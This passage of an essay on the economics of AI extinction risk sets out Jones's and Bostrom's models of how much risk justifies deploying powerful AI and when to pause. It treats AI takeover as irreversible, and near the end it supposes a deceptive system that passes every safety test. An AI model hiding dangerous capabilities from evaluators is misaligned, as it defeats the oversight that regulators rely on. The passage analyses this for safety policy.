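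The other main line of work is about how much extinction risk to accept for faster growth. Jones (2023) presents two models in *The A.I. Dilemma*. In the simpler one, AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a constant annual risk of extinction. With logarithmic utility and a 1% annual risk, society should use the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. At 2%, society should not use the AI at all, so a disagreement between experts over 1% and 2% can determine whether to use it.

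Jones's second model has a single, immediate risk of extinction and gives the highest risk worth taking. That maximum depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, there is a ceiling on how good wealth can make life, so even infinite consumption justifies little risk. Longer lives justify far more risk, because lives gained and lives lost are measured in the same units. The pooled 4.1% from the two-period example would pass under a limit of 4.9% and fail under one of 1.9%. The panel's equal-weight figure of 11.3% would pass in the last column for every value of γ. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death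 of 10% of the population, and acknowledges that many people would disagree and want lower limits.

The model offers only a choice between using AI and never using it, so it cannot account for option value. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until safety work can lower the risk no further before applying these limits. *‘The AI Dilemma’* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, which had returned a local optimum instead of the global one. With the error corrected, pausing was optimal in some further cases.

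The April 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)* treats an AI takeover as irreversible, with no room for trial and error. If people cannot reduce the extinction risk to zero, a benevolent planner may prefer to forgo transformative AI. This result reverses only under the assumption that utility can rise without limit, and even then the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk.

### The people who die during a delay

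Bostrom objects that the present is not safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching now rather than never then raises life expectancy if

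(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The inequality holds for any risk below 97%.

That is a choice between now and never, and Bostrom goes on to let people wait while safety work reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the current death rate (1/40 a year), m₁ the rate after success (1/1,400), and r the continuous rate at which the risk falls. People should launch when the risk has dropped to

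(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If the risk starts at E's 50%, the formula gives these waiting times.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

Waits are short when safety improves very fast, because the work is soon done, and also when it barely improves, because waiting achieves little. Bostrom expects the fastest progress once researchers have the finished system but have not yet deployed it. He therefore favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before full deployment. When the risk is uncertain and tests are informative, he recommends letting the test results determine when to launch instead of fixing a date in advance.

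These numbers are based only on the life expectancy of people alive now. Bostrom's earlier work showed that very long delays could be justified if future generations also counted. Readers who commented online on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that leaving out future generations practically determines the answer, and that existing people care whether humanity continues. Bostrom replied that he was examining one moral view among several and did not endorse it as the whole truth. Other readers complained that he treats medical progress without superintelligence as a side case. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances, though Bostrom says the analysis implies no particular policy by itself.

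Delaying deployment can save lives on balance even if only existing people count. At the present rate, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of everyone alive. So even if deployment would end all deaths at once, a year's delay would save lives if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. In the two-period example, waiting cuts the chance of catastrophe from 4.1% to 1.6%. That is 200 million fewer expected deaths, equal to about three years of deaths from all causes. This estimate leaves out the people who would go on dying if E proved right and the body never deployed the system. The death toll from delay would probably be smaller than assumed here, since no single system is likely to end all deaths immediately. Bostrom himself expects medical advances from systems just short of general intelligence to need long clinical trials and time to reach patients.

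A delay can also do harm that later approval would not undo. Bostrom warns that work may move to less careful developers or to the military, and that computing power may build up during a pause, making progress more sudden once it ends. A pause may also become permanent if people extend it each time it is due to end. He thinks that allowing deployment only when a system meets safety standards, as certification does, might be better in theory than a ban, but that the standards would be hard to specify precisely. A body that chooses to wait should at least state what it hopes to learn and when it will decide again.

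### Could the body learn enough before deployment?

The case for waiting fails if no safe study can distinguish E's view from the others'. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk is not encouraging, since one of the best tests its participants found would be expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap between their views. If that is roughly equivalent to a 5% chance of learning the truth, waiting is better in the two-period example only if the delay reduces the payoff by less than 14%.

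Concealment is a more serious problem. If E expects even a dangerous system to pass every test, waiting for the results is worth only 0.13B, slightly less than certifying at once. Years of limited use without incident would not reassure E either, although in Acemoglu and Lensman's model they steadily lower the probability of disaster. But the body doesn't need a very powerful test. If the delay reduces the payoff by a tenth, a test that caught a deceptive system one time in ten, and never gave a false alarm, would increase the value of waiting to 0.17B.

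Waiting can also be worthwhile when nobody learns who is right, if developers use the time to make the system safer. If a year of work halved the risk on both views, certifying afterwards would be worth 0.52B. The work would only have to lower the pooled risk from 4.07% to 3.99% to make up for a delay that reduces the payoff by a tenth, and the same is true for the panel on which everyone agrees.
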